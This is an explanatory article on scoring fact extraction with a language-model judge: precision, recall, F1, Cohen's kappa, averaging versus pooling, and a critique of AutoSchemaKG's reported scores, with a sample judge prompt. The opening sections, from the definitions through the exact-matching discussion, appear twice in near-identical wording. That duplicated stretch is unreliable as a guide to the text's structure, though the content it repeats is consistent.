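# Using a language model to count wrong and missing facts in an extraction, and how far to trust the counts

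## What do precision, recall and F1 mean for extracted facts, and why use a model as judge?

Fact extraction turns text into a list of separate statements that a database can hold. For example, a drug company may want the diet and anaesthetic recorded in thirty years of animal study reports, and a central bank may want the terms of a security from its prospectus. The program that extracts the facts is called the extractor, and today it is usually a large language model with a prompt. It often outputs triples, which are facts written as subject, relation and object, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw).

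People who rely on an extractor want to know how many mistakes it makes. The usual measures are precision, recall and F1, which are calculated from the number of facts the extractor got right, got wrong and left out. Increasingly, a second language model does the counting.

### Counting the facts in a passage

Take two sentences as the source:

> Born in Warsaw, Marie Curie studied in Paris and married Pierre Curie. The couple shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with Henri Becquerel.

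A careful reader might find six facts here, though another could reasonably split the text into smaller facts and count more. Suppose an extractor returns five triples.

| Triple | Source supports it? | Extractor returned it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) | yes | yes | true positive |
| (Marie Curie, studied in, Paris) | yes | yes | true positive |
| (Marie Curie, married, Pierre Curie) | yes | yes | true positive |
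| (Marie Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Physics) | yes | yes | true positive |
| (Pierre Curie, born in, Paris) | no | yes | wrong fact |
| (Pierre Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Physics) | yes | no | missing fact |
| (Henri Becquerel, won, Nobel Prize in Physics) | yes | no | missing fact |

A true positive is an extracted fact that the source supports. A wrong fact, or false positive, is an extracted fact that the source does not support. Pierre Curie was born in Paris, but the triple counts as wrong because nothing in the passage supports it. An extractor that adds true facts from its training data has still failed at extraction. A missing fact, or false negative, is one that the extractor should have taken from the source but did not.

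Precision is the share of extracted facts that are correct, here 4 out of 5, or 0.80. Recall is the share of the facts in the source that the extractor returned, here 4 out of 6, or 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.67 / (0.80 + 0.67) ≈ 0.73

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. An extractor that returned only the Warsaw triple would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/6. Its F1 would be 0.29, while the ordinary average would be 0.58, which is too high for a system that missed five of the six triples.

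These formulas leave out true negatives, which are triples that the source does not support and the extractor did not return. There is no limit to the number of such triples, which include (Marie Curie, born in, Lima) and (Marie Curie, born in, Oslo). Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, would count every one of them as a success. The standard example, given in the University of Mannheim's search-engine lecture *Evaluation in IR* (2020), is a search engine that returns nothing and is still 98% accurate because 98% of documents are irrelevant to the query.

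True negatives are countable when the extractor fills in a fixed form. *From archive to resource* (Vieira-Vieira, Schneider Chernov and colleagues, 2026) describes language models at Bayer and Roche that fill in set fields, such as fasting and anaesthesia, from old animal study reports. A field is a true negative if the experts found no value for it and the extractor left it empty. These fields still don't affect precision or recall.

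### Why matching strings fails and human grading is slow

The simplest way to count is to have people write an answer key, a list of the correct facts for each document, and let a program check which extracted triples match it letter for letter. This fails when the key and the extraction use different names for the same thing. *Improving Automatic Evaluation of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Biomedical Relation Extraction* (Laskar, Jahan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the key has the drug as "dex" and the extractor returns "dexamethasone". Exact matching counts this as two errors, a wrong fact because the extracted triple isn't in the key, and a missing fact because the key's triple isn't in the extraction. If the extractor above had written "Marie Skłodowska Curie" in its four correct triples, its precision, recall and F1 would all have dropped to zero.

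Exact matching can miss most correct answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured this on question answering, a neighbouring task where a model names, say, the author of a book or someone's spouse. Exact matching recognised between 19% and 40% of the correct answers, depending on question type. A language model that compared each answer with the key recognised practically all of them, and between 91% and 100% of the answers it accepted were right. Exact matching was still more than 98% accurate, because it rejected every wrong answer and wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1. These answers were single names, whereas a triple has three parts that can each vary in wording, so I expect exact matching to do no better on triples.

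## What do precision, recall and F1 mean for extracted facts, and why use a model as judge?

Fact extraction turns text into a list of separate statements that a database can store. For example, a drug company may want to extract the diet and anaesthetic recorded in thirty years of animal study reports, and a central bank may want to extract the terms of a security from its prospectus. The program that does this is called the extractor, and today it is usually a large language model with a prompt. It often outputs triples, which are facts written as subject, relation and object, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw).

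People who rely on an extractor want to know how many mistakes it makes. The usual measures are precision, recall and F1, which are calculated from the number of facts the extractor got right, got wrong and left out. Increasingly, a second language model counts them.

### Counting the facts in a passage

Take two sentences as the source:

> Born in Warsaw, Marie Curie studied in Paris and married Pierre Curie. The couple shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with Henri Becquerel.

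A careful reader might find six facts here, though another could divide the text more finely and justify a larger number. Suppose an extractor returns five triples.

| Triple | Source supports it? | Extractor returned it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) | yes | yes | true positive |
| (Marie Curie, studied in, Paris) | yes | yes | true positive |
| (Marie Curie, married, Pierre Curie) | yes | yes | true positive |
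| (Marie Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Physics) | yes | yes | true positive |
| (Pierre Curie, born in, Paris) | no | yes | wrong fact |
| (Pierre Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Physics) | yes | no | missing fact |
| (Henri Becquerel, won, Nobel Prize in Physics) | yes | no | missing fact |

A true positive is an extracted fact that the source supports. A wrong fact, or false positive, is an extracted fact that the source does not support, even if it is true and the extractor learned it from its training data. Pierre Curie did come from Paris, for example, but the triple counts as wrong because nothing in the passage supports it. A missing fact, or false negative, is one that the extractor should have taken from the source but did not.

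Precision is the share of extracted facts that are correct, here 4 out of 5, or 0.80. Recall is the share of the facts in the source that the extractor returned, here 4 out of 6, or 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.67 / (0.80 + 0.67) ≈ 0.73

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its inputs. An extractor that returned only the Warsaw triple would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/6. The ordinary average of those is 0.58, which is too high for a system that missed five of the six facts, while F1 is 0.29.

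These formulas do not use true negatives. A true negative is a triple that the source does not support and the extractor did not return, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Lima), and the number of such triples is unlimited. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, would count every one of them as a success. The University of Mannheim's lecture *Evaluation in IR* (2020) gives the standard example of a search engine that returns nothing and is still 98% accurate, because 98% of documents are irrelevant to the query.

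True negatives are countable when the extractor fills in a fixed form. *From archive to resource* (Vieira-Vieira, Schneider Chernov and colleagues, 2026) describes language models at Bayer and Roche that fill in set fields, such as fasting and anaesthesia, from old animal study reports. A field is a true negative if the experts recorded no value for it and the extractor left it empty. These fields still don't affect precision or recall.

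### Why string matching fails and human grading is slow

The simplest way to count is to have people write an answer key, a list of the correct facts for each document, and let a program check which extracted triples match it letter for letter. This fails when the key and the extraction use different names for the same thing. *Improving Automatic Evaluation of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Biomedical Relation Extraction* (Laskar, Jahan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the key has a drug as "dex" and the extractor returns "dexamethasone". Exact matching counts this as both a wrong fact, because the extracted triple isn't in the key, and a missing fact, because the key's triple isn't in the extraction. If the extractor above had written "Marie Skłodowska Curie" in its four correct triples, its precision, recall and F1 would all have dropped to zero.

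Exact matching can miss most correct answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured this on question answering, a related task where a model names, say, the author of a book or someone's spouse. Exact matching recognised between 19% and 40% of the correct answers, depending on the type of question. A language model that compared each answer with the key recognised practically all of them, and between 91% and 100% of the answers it accepted were right. Exact matching was still more than 98% accurate, because wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1 and it rejected every wrong one. These answers were single names, whereas a triple has three parts that can each vary in wording, so exact matching probably does no better on triples.

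A looser comparison helps with little besides typing errors. *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (2026), a study at the German central bank, counts an extracted value as a match when it is more than 80% similar to a human annotation. One of its two ways of computing similarity is fuzzy string matching, which scores how closely two strings agree. Applied to drug names, this rule would accept "betamethasone" as a match for "dexamethasone", a different drug, because the names differ in only 2 of 13 letters and are about 85% similar. It would reject "Dex", which is short for dexamethasone but shares only 3 of its 13 letters, about 23%.

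People who know the subject do not make that mistake, but grading takes them a long time. Vieira-Vieira and colleagues report that an expert at Bayer needed about 86 hours to fill in 44 fields for 205 studies, or 25 minutes a study, while the extractor took 1.6 minutes. The expert was preparing a key, and checking a finished extraction may be faster, but a grader must still read the report to notice what is missing. At 25 minutes each, a thousand reports would take more than 400 hours. Developers also change their prompts repeatedly (the Bayer team reviewed the output by hand after each round), and every change produces a new extraction to grade.

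### The language model as judge

This is the reason to use a judge, a language model that grades the extractor's output. It receives the extraction, something to compare it with and written instructions, and it returns verdicts. The instructions can list differences to overlook. *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* instructs its judge to ignore scanning errors and differences in formatting, language and singular or plural. It also adds rules for each field, such as which subtypes of a financial instrument count as the same. The judge gives reasons for its scores, and the developers used those reasons to improve the instructions.

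In key-based judging, the model compares the extraction with an answer key, which someone has to write. Vieira-Vieira and colleagues give their judge an extracted value, the expert's value and a description of the field, and it classifies the extracted value as correct, partially correct or incorrect. *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (2025) applies the same idea to triples. A program pairs each extracted triple with the most similar one in the key, and a model then decides whether the two mean the same thing. That is a narrow question, and a model that knows the vocabulary has a fair chance of answering it correctly.

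In source-based judging, the judge has only the source text to check the extraction against. *AutoSchemaKG* (2025), which builds very large collections of triples, gives the model DeepSeek-V3 a document and the triples that a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, extracted from it. DeepSeek-V3 identifies the incorrect triples, then lists facts in the text that the extraction missed. The method works on any text because nobody has to prepare anything for each document. But the judge has to decide what the text supports and which facts it contains. *AutoSchemaKG* defines recall as a share of "all ground-truth triples in the text", and in practice the judge's reading of the text is used as that ground truth.

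### The judge's own errors

A judge can be wrong about an extractor's errors, and the usual terms make the two kinds of mistake easy to confuse. In *AutoSchemaKG*, a "false positive" is a wrong triple from the extractor. The statistical literature on judges applies the same terms to the judge's verdicts, where "positive" means that the judge accepted an answer as correct. So (Pierre Curie, born in, Paris) is a false positive of the extractor, and if the judge accepts it, it is also a false positive of the judge. A writer who uses "positive" to mean "error found" would call the judge's mistake a false negative.

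Plainer names avoid this. A false alarm is a report that a fact is wrong or missing when it isn't. A missed error is a failure to report a fact that is wrong or missing. On the Curie passage, if the judge accepts Pierre's birthplace, perhaps because it is true, that is a missed error, and the extractor's measured precision rises from 0.80 to 1. If the judge lists Pierre's Nobel Prize as missing but overlooks Becquerel's, that is another missed error. If it also lists (Marie Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Chemistry) as missing, that is a false alarm, because the passage doesn't mention that prize, even though she won it in 1911.

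Three rates describe how often these things happen:

- The acceptance rate on correct facts is the share of truly correct extracted facts that the judge accepts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, call it sensitivity.
- The rejection rate on wrong facts is the share of truly wrong extracted facts that the judge rejects, which they call specificity.
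- The detection rate for missing facts is the share of truly missing facts that the judge lists.

The first two come from work on judging answers as correct or incorrect, and they apply to triples unchanged. The detection rate has no ready-made counterpart in that work, because a missing fact is not an item on a list that the judge can accept or reject. The rate of false alarms about missing facts has no natural denominator, because nobody can count the true negatives, which are the facts that the judge rightly left unlisted.

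A judge's overall accuracy cannot replace these rates, because it can be high even when the judge never rejects a wrong fact. Lee and colleagues describe the extreme case of a judge that accepts everything. Its acceptance rate is 100% on correct facts, its rejection rate is zero on wrong ones, and it gives every system a perfect score. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), which describes a research agent that stores its findings as triples, reports that only 2.4% of 6,014 extracted triples, about 144, were anomalous. A judge that accepted all 6,014 would be right 97.6% of the time.

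### Cohen's kappa

Researchers who test a judge usually have people grade some of the same facts, then report how closely the judge and the people agree. Raw agreement can be misleadingly high when one answer is common. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a teaching page at the University of York, describes an observer who always answers "no" and appears to agree well with a colleague simply because the colleague often answers "no" too. Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

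Suppose two raters grade 100 extracted facts. Both call 90 correct, both call 4 wrong, and the remaining 6 split evenly.

| | Rater B: correct | Rater B: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: correct | 90 | 3 | 93 |
| Rater A: wrong | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

They agree on 94 facts. Now imagine that each rater hands out 93 "correct" and 7 "wrong" labels at random. Both would say "correct" with probability 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.8649 and both would say "wrong" with probability 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0049, so chance alone gives an agreement of about 0.87. Kappa is the part of the remaining room that the raters actually fill:

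κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.54

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the raters still agreed on 94% of the facts but half the facts were wrong (both raters marked the same 47 "correct" and the same 47 "wrong"), chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.88. A rater who accepted all 100 facts would agree with rater A 93% of the time but have a kappa of exactly 0.

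The low figure is informative here. Suppose rater A is a person whose labels are right and rater B is the judge. The judge accepts 90 of the 93 correct facts (97%) but rejects only 4 of the 7 wrong ones (57%). It misses three of the seven errors, which the 94% agreement does not show.

Statisticians dispute kappa. McHugh's 2012 review of agreement statistics for medical research cites a comparison of human and automated detection of abnormal blood samples with 94.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.555, almost the numbers above. McHugh doubts that a laboratory can judge from kappa alone whether its readings are good. The chance correction assumes that raters guess, and trained raters mostly do not. McHugh advises reporting both percent agreement and kappa. Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. The kappa of 0.54 from 100 facts has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.18 to 0.90, by the standard-error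 formula in that review.

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, go further and propose replacing kappa with AC1, a statistic that hardly falls when one category dominates. Their three evaluators sorted 57 clinical trials by whether the trial randomised individuals or whole communities. Agreement was 84.2%, kappa 0.042 and AC1 0.881. They treat the low kappa as a paradox, but one evaluator assigned 4 trials to the community group, another 6 and the third none, so the three agreed little on the rare category. That may not matter much to medical reviewers, but in a judged extraction the rare category is usually the wrong facts. AC1 for the 100 facts above is 0.93, so it is no more useful as a warning than the raw 94% agreement.

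## How does a judge's list of errors become precision, recall and F1?

A source-based judge returns a list of wrong facts and a list of missing facts. A program can calculate precision, recall and F1 using only the lengths of those lists and the number of extracted triples.

### From two lists to three scores

In *AutoSchemaKG*, the judge DeepSeek-V3 writes both lists for each document. The researchers prefer this to "subjective scoring", where a judge might give the extraction 8 out of 10. Anyone who doubts a count can check the items on the list.

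Let E be the number of extracted triples, W the number that the judge lists as wrong, and M the number of facts that it lists as missing. The judge does not have to list the correct triples, because they are whatever remains after subtracting the wrong ones, E − W. Precision is their share of everything extracted:

precision = (E − W) / E

Recall also needs the number of facts in the source, which nobody has counted. The procedure assumes that the source contains the correct triples plus the facts on the judge's missing list, and nothing else:

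recall = (E − W) / (E − W + M)

Putting both into the formula for F1 gives

F1 = 2(E − W) / (2(E − W) + W + M)

so F1 depends only on the number of correct triples and the total number of errors, W + M.

Suppose an extractor returns 20 triples from a report, and the judge lists 2 of them as wrong and 3 facts as missing. That leaves 18 correct triples. Precision is 18/20 = 0.90, recall is 18/21 = 0.857, and F1 is 36/41 = 0.878.

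The 21 in the recall calculation is much less certain than the 20 in the precision calculation. A program can count the extracted triples, and the judge only has to give a verdict on each. To count the missing facts, the judge has to search the whole text for things nobody has pointed out. People find this hard too. In *Iterative Zero-Shot LLM Prompting for Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023), human assessors listed missing entities but not missing relations, because the relations took more effort to find. The paper could therefore report only precision for relations, not recall or F1.

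### What happens when the missing list is too short

Suppose the report in the example really contains 9 facts that the extractor missed, and the judge listed only 3 of them. True recall is 18/27 = 0.667 and true F1 is 36/47 = 0.766. The scores rise as the judge's list gets shorter, although the extraction stays the same:

| Missing facts listed, out of 9 | Assumed number of facts in the source | Recall | F1 |
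|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 27 | 0.667 | 0.766 |
| 6 | 24 | 0.750 | 0.818 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.857 | 0.878 |
| 0 | 18 | 1.000 | 0.947 |

Every missing fact that the judge fails to list inflates recall. If R is the true recall and d is the judge's detection rate for missing facts, and the judge makes no other mistakes, then

measured recall = R / (R + d(1 − R))

With R = 0.667 and d = 1/3, this gives 0.857 again. The inflation is usually larger for poor extractors than for good ones. At the same detection rate, a true recall of 0.95 becomes 0.98, while a true recall of 0.30 becomes 0.56. The judge still ranks the two extractors correctly, but the gap between them shrinks from 0.65 to 0.42.

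If the judge wrongly reports a missing fact, recall falls. If it accepts a wrong triple, both precision and recall rise, because the triple counts as correct in both formulas. For example, say an extraction has 20 triples, 4 of them wrong, and 3 facts are missing. If the judge catches only 2 of the wrong triples, precision comes out as 0.90 instead of 0.80, and recall as 0.857 instead of 0.842.

Repetition also inflates recall. The formula adds extracted triples to missing facts, but an extractor can return one fact as several triples with different wordings. Suppose it returned each of its 18 correct facts three times and still missed 9. It would have 54 correct triples, and recall would be 54/63 = 0.857 instead of 0.667, even though it found no additional facts.

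When two extractors process the same document, comparing E − W + M for each can reveal some of these problems with little extra work. The document has a fixed number of facts, so the two totals should be about the same. If the total is 21 for one extractor and 15 for the other, either the judge's lists are incomplete or the extractors divide the text into facts differently. Either way, their recall figures are not comparable.

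### The double error

Suppose the source says that Marie Curie studied in Paris, and the extractor returns (Marie Curie, studied in, Warsaw). This triple is a wrong fact, so it adds 1 to W. The correct triple, (Marie Curie, studied in, Paris), is not in the extraction, so the same error also adds 1 to M as a missing fact.

*Doing Named Entity Recognition?* (Manning, 2006) describes this problem for programs that find the names of people, places and organisations in text. F1 penalises a program at least twice for finding a name but getting its label or boundaries wrong, and only once for missing the name. It therefore rewards a program for leaving out anything it is moderately unsure of. Manning's own program made 887 errors on a standard English test set, and 649 of them were errors of label, boundary or both.

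In *Fine-Grained Error Analysis and Fair Evaluation of Labeled Spans*, Ortmann (2022) proposes counting a near miss as half a false positive and half a false negative, so that it adds one error in total. This raised F1 from 85.05 to 88.80 for a program that finds names in German text. F1 rose by only about one point for a program that divides sentences into short phrases, where scores were already high.

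In source-based judging, the effect depends on whether the judge lists the true version of a garbled fact as missing. Suppose both wrong triples in the 20-triple example are garbled and their true versions are among the 3 missing facts.

| Treatment of the two garbled facts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge lists them as wrong and their true versions as missing | 0.90 | 0.857 | 0.878 |
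| Judge lists them as wrong only | 0.90 | 0.947 | 0.923 |
| Each counts as half wrong and half missing | 0.947 | 0.90 | 0.923 |
| Extractor leaves both facts out | 1.00 | 0.857 | 0.923 |

Recall differs by 9 points between the top two rows only because of a rule that the judge may never have received. *AutoSchemaKG* does not include such a rule in its description of the method.

Manning argues that a near miss is better than no answer in almost any task. That is plausible for names, since a search for "Leeds" still succeeds if the program marked "Leeds stadium", but less so for facts in a database. If an animal study report gives one anaesthetic and the database records another, a researcher may rely on the false entry, whereas an empty field at least prompts someone to check the report.

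Guessing can still raise F1 when a garbled fact counts as both a wrong fact and a missing one. Suppose an extractor has 18 correct triples, no wrong ones and 3 missing facts, one of which it could guess at. Without the guess, F1 is 36/39 = 0.923. A correct guess raises it to 38/40 = 0.95, and a wrong one lowers it to 36/40 = 0.90. Guessing raises F1 on average if the chance of being right is above 46%, which is half the F1 without the guess. If a garbled fact counted as only one error, a wrong guess would lower F1 no more than leaving the fact out, so tuning an extractor for F1 would never favor leaving a gap. Counting both errors therefore seems the better default for stored facts, provided that the judge's instructions require it.

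### Averaging over documents and pooling the counts

Most tests cover many documents, and there are two common ways to combine the results. Pooling adds up E, W and M across all documents and applies the formulas once. Every fact then has the same weight, so long documents dominate. Averaging calculates the scores for each document and takes their mean, so a page with four facts matters as much as a report with twenty.

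| | E | W | M | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 20 | 2 | 3 | 0.900 | 0.857 | 0.878 |
| Short web page | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.250 | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| Pooled | 24 | 5 | 3 | 0.792 | 0.864 | 0.826 |
| Averaged | | | | 0.575 | 0.929 | 0.639 |

The pooled F1 is the harmonic mean of the pooled precision and recall, but the averaged F1 is not the harmonic mean of the averaged precision and recall. The mean of the two documents' F1 scores is 0.639, while the harmonic mean of the average precision (0.575) and average recall (0.929) is 0.710. The web page's low precision pulls its F1 down to 0.4 despite perfect recall. Averaging precision and recall first hides some of that imbalance, because the report's high precision partly offsets the web page's low precision.

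Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, analysed the two formulas for classifiers, where scores are averaged over classes instead of documents but the algebra is the same. They proved that the F1 of the averages is never lower than the average of the F1 scores, and that the gap can approach 0.5. The gap is largest when some classes have high precision and low recall and others have the reverse. The choice of formula can change which system scores higher. In one of their examples, making a classifier favour one class raises the F1 of the averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers the average of the F1 scores from 0.49 to 0.48. They recommend averaging the F1 scores, and ask researchers at least to state which formula they used. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) still describes two different metrics in use under the name "macro F1".

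Averaging also needs a rule for documents from which the extractor returns nothing, because precision is then 0 divided by 0. Opitz and Burst set such values to zero. Applied to documents, that rule would give the worst possible score to an extractor that correctly returned nothing from a page without facts. Pooling avoids the problem because such a page adds nothing to any of the counts.

### The scores in AutoSchemaKG

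*AutoSchemaKG* reports scores for three kinds of triples. Entity-entity triples link two people, places or things. Event-entity triples link an event, written as a short sentence, to someone or something that took part in it. Event-event triples link two events by time or cause. The texts come from Wikipedia, abstracts of scientific papers, and Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. The last column of the table is calculated from the reported precision and recall.

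| Texts | Triples | Precision | Recall | Reported F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | entity-entity | 99.13 | 90.10 | 94.09 | 94.40 |
| Wikipedia | event-entity | 100.0 | 92.59 | 95.60 | 96.15 |
| Wikipedia | event-event | 99.60 | 93.59 | 96.01 | 96.50 |
| Abstracts | entity-entity | 97.66 | 89.89 | 93.03 | 93.61 |
| Abstracts | event-entity | 100.0 | 94.29 | 96.83 | 97.06 |
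| Abstracts | event-event | 99.54 | 91.31 | 94.94 | 95.25 |
| Web pages | entity-entity | 95.65 | 84.64 | 88.82 | 89.81 |
| Web pages | event-entity | 99.93 | 87.92 | 92.72 | 93.54 |
| Web pages | event-event | 99.86 | 93.20 | 96.16 | 96.42 |

Precision ranges from 95.65 to 100 and recall from 84.64 to 94.29. In every row, the reported F1 is below the harmonic mean of precision and recall, by at most one point. This would happen if the researchers had averaged F1 over documents, but they do not state their method. The 2026 conference version of *AutoSchemaKG* adds two older extraction programs, OpenIE 6 and Stanford OIE, which have larger gaps. On Wikipedia, OpenIE 6 has a precision of 45.92 and a recall of 81.16. Recalculating F1 from those two figures gives 58.65, six points above the reported 52.65.

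It is hard to know how far to trust the judge's lists behind these scores. The appendices print the prompts for extracting triples, naming general concepts and running a multiple-choice test, but not the judge's prompt. Neither version reports how many documents the judge evaluated or any human check of its lists. The 2026 version repeats the evaluation with two other judges, Kimi-K2-Instruct and GPT-4o, and reports that the new extractor still beats the two older programs overall, but it gives no scores from those judges. The agreement supports the ranking but is weak evidence for a recall of 90%, since all three judges could overlook many of the same facts and still rank the extractors alike.

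### The multiple-choice test

*AutoSchemaKG* also tests the extraction with multiple-choice questions, which don't require a judge to list errors. The researchers sampled 200 passages from each of the three collections, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote five questions about each passage. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then answered them under several conditions. On the Wikipedia questions, it got 46.29% right with no text, 65.08% with only the entity-entity triples, and 99.29% with the full passage.

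The triples therefore closed about 35% of the gap between having no text and having the whole passage (18.8 of 53 points), even though the judge had scored their recall at 90.10%.

The two figures can both be right because they measure different things. The extraction prompt specifies nouns linked by verbs, and an extractor can find 90% of such relations while missing most of the passage's other content. The prompt for the questions also covers factual claims, numerical data and definitions, many of which do not fit into a triple about two entities. The event triples probably hold much of that information, since the model answered 92.69% of the questions correctly with those alone and 93.30% with both kinds. A correct triple can also lack the detail needed to answer a question. For example, (Pierre Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Physics) does not give the year.

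This explanation assumes that the judge counted only missing relations between entities when it graded the entity triples. The paper gives no rule for sorting missing facts by type. If the judge was supposed to list every fact in the passage, 90.10% is far too high, and the multiple-choice result would suggest that it overlooked many of them.

The older programs give another reason for caution. All the figures in the next table are for Wikipedia, with the same 8-billion-parameter model answering.

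| Extraction | Judged precision | Judged recall | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenIE 6 | 45.92 | 81.16 | 87.72 |
| Stanford OIE | 78.50 | 93.31 | 74.31 |
| Entity-entity triples | 99.13 | 90.10 | 65.08 |

OpenIE 6 has the lowest judged recall and by far the best answers. On the abstracts and the web pages, the order by judged recall is the exact reverse of the order by correct answers. This may be partly because a clumsy triple can still be useful to a reader. *AutoSchemaKG* describes how Stanford OIE reduced a sentence about a motor race to pieces such as "revived by Verizon IndyCar Series in 2016", without identifying the race. A strict judge could reject a triple built on that phrase, but the triple would help answer a question about who revived the race. Repeated triples could also have raised judged recall for some extractors, though the paper doesn't report how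 common they are.

The multiple-choice test has only five questions, chosen by another language model, and they cover a small part of a long passage. An extraction with many wrong facts can also score well, as OpenIE 6's did even though the judge marked more than half of its triples wrong. The test works best as a check on recall, where a large disagreement with the judge is a reason to read some passages and look for missing facts by hand.

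### A judge prompt that leaves the counting to code

If a judge reports only totals, nobody can check them, and a total may not match the items the judge identified. *Beyond Questions* (2026), which evaluates the triples that language models produce from their own knowledge, publishes prompts that avoid this by asking about one triple at a time. The judge replies in JSON, which programs can read, with its reasoning and a verdict that the evidence entails the triple, contradicts it or leaves it undetermined. For precision, the evidence is a set of retrieved passages. For recall, the judge checks a triple from a reference list against everything the model produced.

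Source-based judging has no reference list, so the judge has to write the missing facts itself. A prompt for that could read:

```
You will receive a SOURCE TEXT, a numbered list of TRIPLES,
and the SCOPE RULES that the extractor followed.

PART 1. Check every triple, in order. For each one, give:
- id: the number of the triple
- verdict: "supported", "contradicted" or "not stated"
- quote: the exact words of the source that support or
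  contradict it, or "" if there are none
- repeats: the number of an earlier triple that expresses
  the same fact, or null
Use only the source text. If a triple is true but the source
does not support it, the verdict is "not stated".

PART 2. Read the source again, sentence by sentence. List every
fact that the scope rules include but no supported triple
expresses. For each one, give:
- fact: subject, relation, object
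- quote: the exact words of the source that state it
- corrects: the number of the wrong triple that misstates this
  fact, or null
Put only one relation in each item.

Return JSON with two lists, "triples" and "missing".
Do not give totals, percentages or an overall grade.
```

The code removes repeated triples and counts the rest as E. It counts triples marked "contradicted" or "not stated" as W, since the source supports neither kind. It counts the items in the second list as M. The "corrects" field shows which missing facts belong to a double error, so a developer can calculate the scores with and without those facts.

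Before counting, the code should confirm that every triple has exactly one verdict and that every quote occurs in the source. The quote check catches invented facts, which would otherwise become false alarms. A real quote may still not support the item beside it, so a person needs to read a sample. Judges also overlook some missing facts, and checking quotes cannot find those. The code should save E, W and M for each document along with the lists, because the pooled scores cannot be calculated from the averaged scores alone.

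## How does the procedure change when a human answer key exists?

With an answer key, the judge no longer searches the source for missing facts. It decides whether an extracted fact and an entry in the key mean the same thing, and code does the rest. If the extractor returned E facts, the key has K entries and the judge confirmed T matches, then E − T facts are wrong and K − T facts are missing:

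precision = T / E

recall = T / K

In the earlier example of a report with 27 facts, a source-based judge that found only 3 of the 9 missing facts inflated recall from 0.667 to 0.857. A key-based judge cannot inflate recall this way, because people set the total of 27. It can still misjudge matches, and if it rejects a correct one, it adds two errors, one wrong fact and one missing fact, just as exact matching does with "dex" and "dexamethasone".

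### One label per field

Forms with fixed fields are the easiest case, because the field name shows which two values to compare. In the Bayer and Roche study of old animal reports, the judge compares those values without seeing the report itself. Besides "correct", "partially correct" and "incorrect", Vieira-Vieira and colleagues define three labels for cases where the extractor or the key has no value. They then turn the labels into a confusion matrix, which sorts every field into one of four groups:

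| Key | Extractor | Example | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| value | full or partial match | "Oral" for "Oral Gavage" | true positive |
| value | different value | "Kliba Nafag #3436" for the diet "Provimi Kliba 3437" | false positive |
| no value | value | "fasted" for "Not Available" | false positive |
| value | blank | no animal supplier, although the key names one | false negative |
| no value | blank | no animal supplier in either | true negative |

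Partial matches get full credit, so the scores depend heavily on how the prompt defines a partial match. In Bayer's prompt, dates are either right or wrong, but an address with the right country and no city is partially correct. So is the range "19-24" when the key has "22-25", because the two overlap. If an extractor returned nine values, five fully correct and two partially correct, its precision would be 7/9 = 0.78 under this rule and 5/9 = 0.56 if only full matches counted. The paper reports no human check of the judge's labels.

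### Does a wrong value also count as missing?

Suppose the key has values for 10 fields, and the extractor gets 7 right and 2 wrong and leaves 1 blank. Precision is 7/9, but recall depends on the scoring rule. Vieira-Vieira and colleagues count only blanks as false negatives, which gives 7/8. In *Beyond Exact Match*, a study of extracting product attributes such as brand and colour, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) divide the number of correct fields by the number that have a value in the key. This gives 7/10, which is recall in the usual sense.

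The blanks-only rule has an odd consequence. Suppose the extractor fills the blank field with a wrong guess:

| | Precision | Recall (blanks only) | F1 (blanks only) | Recall (wrong values too) | F1 (wrong values too) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One field blank | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Wrong guess instead | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Under the blanks-only rule, the wrong guess raises recall to 1 and leaves F1 unchanged. An extractor that filled in every field would have perfect recall as long as it got at least one right.

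Roche's extractor has a recall of 100% and a precision of 73% for the anaesthetic used before blood collection. Vieira-Vieira and colleagues conclude that the model "identified nearly all relevant information", but the 100% only means that the extractor never left the field blank when the key had a value. It may still have entered the wrong drug, and they mention that it repeatedly confused anaesthetics with the agents used for euthanasia. If every false positive was a wrong drug, recall would be 73% under the stricter rule, which also counts a wrong value as a missing one. If every false positive was a value for a field that the key leaves empty, recall would stay at 100%. They do not report how many there were of each.

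The stricter rule is the better default for facts that go into a database, for the same reason that a garbled triple should count as both wrong and missing. It also helps to report wrong values separately from values given for fields the answer key leaves empty.

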